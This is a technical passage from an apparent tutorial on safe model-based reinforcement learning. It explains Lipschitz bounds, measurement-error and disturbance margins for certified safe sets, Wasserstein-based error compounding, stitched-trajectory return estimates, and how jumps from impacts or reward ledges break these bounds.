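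Updating can be slower than solving the game again when the data change many parts of it. In a test on a 35 by 35 grid with 50 poorly covered regions, updating took 373 seconds, compared with 122 for a fresh solution. Even a 45 by 45 grid produced a game with about 1.2 million positions, and the paper acknowledges that the approach is hard to scale to systems with many state variables.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so these intervals would be infinitely wide. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) uses intervals for f that hold everywhere at once with a chosen probability. More data can narrow these intervals, but the noise in each new step remains. To explore, the planner assumes the best outcome in each interval. A cautious planner could assume the worst instead, but its guarantee would cover only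 the expected return, and only with the chosen probability.

### Errors in the measurements themselves

The game method still needs exact measurements of the state. Bajelani and colleagues drop this requirement for the DDH, which assumes the worst velocity that each recording allows. They also add disturbances, such as wind, that affect the system while it runs. The ball of possible velocities around each recorded velocity now has the radius

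L · (distance to the measured state + σₓ) + 2 · L_d · d + σᵥ

Here σₓ and σᵥ are the largest errors in the measured state and velocity, d is the largest disturbance, and L_d limits how strongly a disturbance affects the velocity. The disturbance counts twice because it may have helped the system during the recording and may hinder it later.

For the boat above the weir, suppose position readings may be off by 0.05 and speed readings by 0.02, and gusts can add or remove 0.03 of speed. With L = L_d = 1, every worst rate falls by 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.13, so the certified set begins at 0.73 instead of 0.6. These are true positions. To allow for the 0.05 reading error, the crew should stay where the position reading is at least 0.78.

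More recordings reduce the distance term but not the terms for measurement error, because the instruments may have a constant bias. If a disturbance simply adds to the velocity, its term need not cause any loss eventually. Suppose the boat moves at 0.4 in still air and the crew record 0.43 in the most helpful gust. Subtracting 0.06, the difference between the best and worst gusts, gives 0.37, which is the boat's speed in the worst gust. Bajelani and colleagues prove that the loss from disturbances vanishes if the data near every state include the best control together with the most favourable disturbance. In a test with disturbances of up to 0.1 and no measurement noise, 500 short recordings were enough for the computed safe set to match the true one.

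Their second test simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second that had to stay within 10 metres of the centreline, although its controller's estimates could be wrong by 0.2 metres in position and 2 degrees in heading. From 2,000 recorded runs, the method certified a set of safe states that lay inside the true safe set. It missed some safe states because it assumes the worst possible estimation error at every moment. The Lipschitz bounds came from the simulator's equations, as they did for the lunar lander.

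### Why nearby points give bad slopes

Many instruments measure position but not velocity, so the user has to divide the change between two measurements by the time between them, Tₛ. If the control and disturbance stay constant in between, the velocity error is at most

½ · L · M · Tₛ + 2σₓ/Tₛ

where M is the system's highest speed. The first term arises because the velocity itself changes: in time s the system moves at most M · s, so its velocity changes by at most L · M · s, and the average change over the interval is at most half the final one. The second term arises because each of the two measurements may be off by σₓ. Measuring more often shrinks the first term and inflates the second. With the constants from one of the paper's tests (L = 1, M = 2.35 and σₓ = 0.028), the limits are:

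| Time between measurements | From changing velocity | From measurement error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.06 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 0.22 s | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.36 s | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 s | 0.94 | 0.07 | 1.01 |

The total is smallest when Tₛ = 2 · √(σₓ/(L · M)), or about 0.22 seconds here. Bajelani and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.36 and 0.8 seconds, and 0.36 gave the largest safe set. They call 0.36 the optimum, although their formula gives a smaller value with the constants they list.

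The same division makes noisy estimates of the Lipschitz constant too large. Suppose a function has a slope of 1 everywhere and each output measurement may be off by up to 0.01. Two points 1 apart give a slope between 0.98 and 1.02, but two points 0.001 apart can give anything from −19 to 21. Without a correction, an estimator that keeps the largest slope therefore tends to get worse as the data become denser.

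### Comparing random outcomes

If the noise has no useful limits, or if it changes from state to state, one can compare the whole probability distributions of next states. The Wasserstein distance does this by pairing the outcomes of one distribution with those of another:

W(P, Q) = the smallest average distance between paired outcomes, over all ways of pairing P with Q

Random dynamics are Lipschitz with constant K if, for any two states x and z and the same action, the next-state distributions are at most K · ‖x − z‖ apart.

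Suppose an action moves the system one unit left or right with equal probability. From 0 it reaches −1 or 1, and from 0.2 it reaches −0.8 or 1.2. Pairing left with left and right with right gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.2, the same as the distance between the starting states, so K = 1. The two distributions share no outcomes, so some other measures would treat them as completely different. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance.

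The definition permits large random jumps. Suppose the next state is either 0 or 10, and the probability of 10 is 0.50 from one state and 0.51 from another 0.1 away. Turning one distribution into the other means moving a probability of 0.01 over a distance of 10, so the distributions are 0.1 apart, the same distance as the states, and K is again 1.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this definition to study how a learned model's errors build up over several steps. If every one-step prediction is within ε of the true distribution, then for a fixed sequence of n actions:

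error after n steps ≤ ε · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

Each step multiplies the existing error by at most K and adds at most ε. The argument works with the constant of either the real system or the model, so K can be the smaller of the two. A smooth model can therefore keep the error bound low even if the real system is sensitive, provided its one-step predictions are still accurate. With ε = 0.01, the error after ten steps is at most 0.065 for K = 0.9, 0.1 for K = 1 and 1.13 for K = 1.5. The bound is a sum of the same form as the one in CGRL's jump penalties.

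If rewards change no faster than L_ρ, the expected rewards under two distributions a distance W apart differ by at most L_ρ · W. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this bound to the discounted distribution of all states and actions that a policy visits. If two of these distributions are W apart and the discount is γ per step, the returns differ by at most L_ρ · W/(1 − γ).

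The paper also shows how much a contracting system helps. For deterministic dynamics, one of its limits on the error in return is proportional to

ε / ((1 − γ) · (1 − γη))

where η is the factor by which one step under the policy and the learned model can stretch differences. With γ = 0.99, lowering η from 1 to 0.9 reduces this limit by a factor of about 11.

All these results concern averages, and a policy with a high expected return can still have disastrous runs. The results also assume a limit on the error between the predicted and true distributions. A single recording can't establish that limit because it shows only one outcome.

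### Estimating the average from stitched recordings

Fonteneau and colleagues estimate a policy's expected return without fitting a model. Their system has dynamics f(x, u, w) and rewards ρ(x, u, w), where the disturbance w is drawn afresh at every step from a fixed but unknown distribution. If one could run the policy on the system p times, the average return would be a standard Monte Carlo estimate. Their method imitates these runs with artificial trajectories:

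1. Start at x₀ and calculate the action that the policy would take.
2. Find the unused recording whose state and action are closest, and add its reward.
3. Continue from that recording's next state, and repeat until the trajectory has T steps.
4. Build p such trajectories and average their returns.

CGRL may use a recording several times, but this method uses each one at most once, because reusing a recording would count its one random disturbance twice. The method therefore needs at least p · T recordings.

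The estimate has a bias because the recordings don't match the policy's states and actions exactly. Let α_k be the smallest radius such that every ball of this radius, around any state and action, contains at least k recordings. The bias and the variance satisfy:

|bias| ≤ C · α_{pT}

variance ≤ ( σ/√p + 2 · C · α_{pT} )²

σ is the standard deviation of the policy's real return. C is the sum of the jump weights for all steps, computed with the growth factor L_f · (1 + L_h) for feedback policies. More trajectories reduce σ/√p but use up the nearby recordings, which increases α_{pT}.

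The paper's test shows this trade-off in estimates of the return of a 15-step policy in a system with one state variable. With ten artificial trajectories, the estimates became more accurate as the number of recordings rose to 10,000. With the number of recordings held at 10,000, adding more trajectories eventually made the estimates less accurate, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo estimates kept improving.

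The limit on the bias was far too loose to predict this accuracy. The published formulas give a C of about 47,000 and, for ten trajectories and 10,000 recordings, an α_{pT} of 0.36. The resulting limit on the bias is about 17,000, although no run of this system can return more than 3.2. C is so large because the growth factor is about 2.36 per step, even though the tested policy counteracts deviations.

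To account for bad runs, Fonteneau and colleagues also propose rejecting a policy if too many of its artificial trajectories return less than a chosen amount. This test is an estimate, and the paper gives no guarantee for it.

The analysis assumes that f and ρ are Lipschitz for each fixed value of the disturbance. This excludes the random jump between 0 and 10, because some disturbance values lead to 0 from one state and to 10 from a nearby state. The disturbances must also be independent from step to step. A patient who breaks down a drug slowly, for example, does so at every visit. Unless the state includes this trait, stitching together data from different patients could give a misleading average.

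### Why a jump has no finite constant

Let s(x) be 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. The points −0.05 and 0.05 are 0.1 apart and their outputs differ by 1, so the Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 10. Two points 0.001 apart on either side of 0 would require at least 1,000. Since the points can be arbitrarily close together, no finite constant is large enough.

A user who sees only recordings can easily miss this. Recordings of s taken 0.1 apart have a largest slope of 10, which looks like an ordinary estimate, but halving the spacing doubles the slope. Noise has a similar effect, but it produces steep slopes everywhere rather than only at a jump.

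Impacts cause jumps in the dynamics. Suppose a ball falls at 3 metres per second and rebounds at 80% of its speed, with gravity ignored during a step of 0.1 seconds. From a height of 0.301 metres, the ball ends the step just above the floor, still falling at 3 metres per second. From 0.299 metres, it has just bounced and is rising at 2.4 metres per second. The starting heights differ by only 2 millimetres, but the final velocities differ by 5.4 metres per second. Even closer starting heights would give the same difference in velocity if they were on either side of 0.3 metres.

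Rewards can jump too. Suppose a robot earns 5 at every position up to a ledge at 1 and −100 beyond it. A planner that has recorded the reward at 0.9 and assumes L_ρ = 10 would calculate that the reward at 1.1 is at least 3, when it is actually −100.

### What a planner can know about a jump

If the planner knows where a jump occurs, it can use a separate bound on each side and compare only recordings from the same side. For the function s, a constant of 0 is valid on both sides, so one recording on each side determines the whole function. If the planner knows only that the boundary lies between 0.2 and 0.4, it must allow for the behaviour of either side throughout that strip.

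There can be many separate regions, or modes. A robot with four feet has 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground, and each needs its own bound and recordings. Long plans are also difficult, as they are with local constants, because CGRL's comparison of two copies of the system fails if one copy bounces and the other doesn't. The planner would have to rule this out or follow both possibilities. A game over cells handles this better because it considers one step at a time. The designer can align the cells with the boundaries between modes and, where necessary, include outcomes from both sides in the list of possible outcomes.

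An engineer who doesn't know where a jump occurs but knows its maximum size can treat it as a bounded disturbance. For example, friction on a sliding block always opposes the motion, so the block's acceleration jumps when its velocity changes sign. If friction can change the acceleration by at most 3 metres per second squared, the engineer can leave it out of f and add a disturbance between −3 and 3. The robust DDH then applies, but the radius of every ball grows by 6, so only a small part of the safe set may remain.

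Recording next states instead of accelerations can also help with friction. In a tenth of a second, this friction slows a coasting block by up to 0.3 metres per second, and a block that stops stays at rest. The difference in velocity between two blocks is never larger at the end of the step than at the start, so the jump disappears. The jump can return if friction is stronger at rest than in motion, because the same push may then keep a moving block going but fail to start a stationary one.

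A jump in the reward is often easier to handle because the designer usually wrote the reward and knows where it drops. For the robot near the ledge, the planner can use a substitute reward that starts to fall at 0.5 and reaches −100 at 1, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 210. The substitute never exceeds the true reward, so any return guaranteed under it is also guaranteed under the true reward. Starting the drop at 0.9 would preserve more of the good region but raise the constant to 1,050. Hamilton-Jacobi methods avoid the jump by using the distance to the forbidden region, which changes gradually, instead of a penalty that begins at its border.

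Noise can smooth the expected reward without a substitute reward function. If the robot's final position is uniformly distributed within 0.5 of the intended position, the expected reward falls from 5 to −100 as the intended position moves a distance of 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 105. But the planner must know how the noise is distributed, and even a plan with a good expected reward may send the robot over the ledge in some runs.
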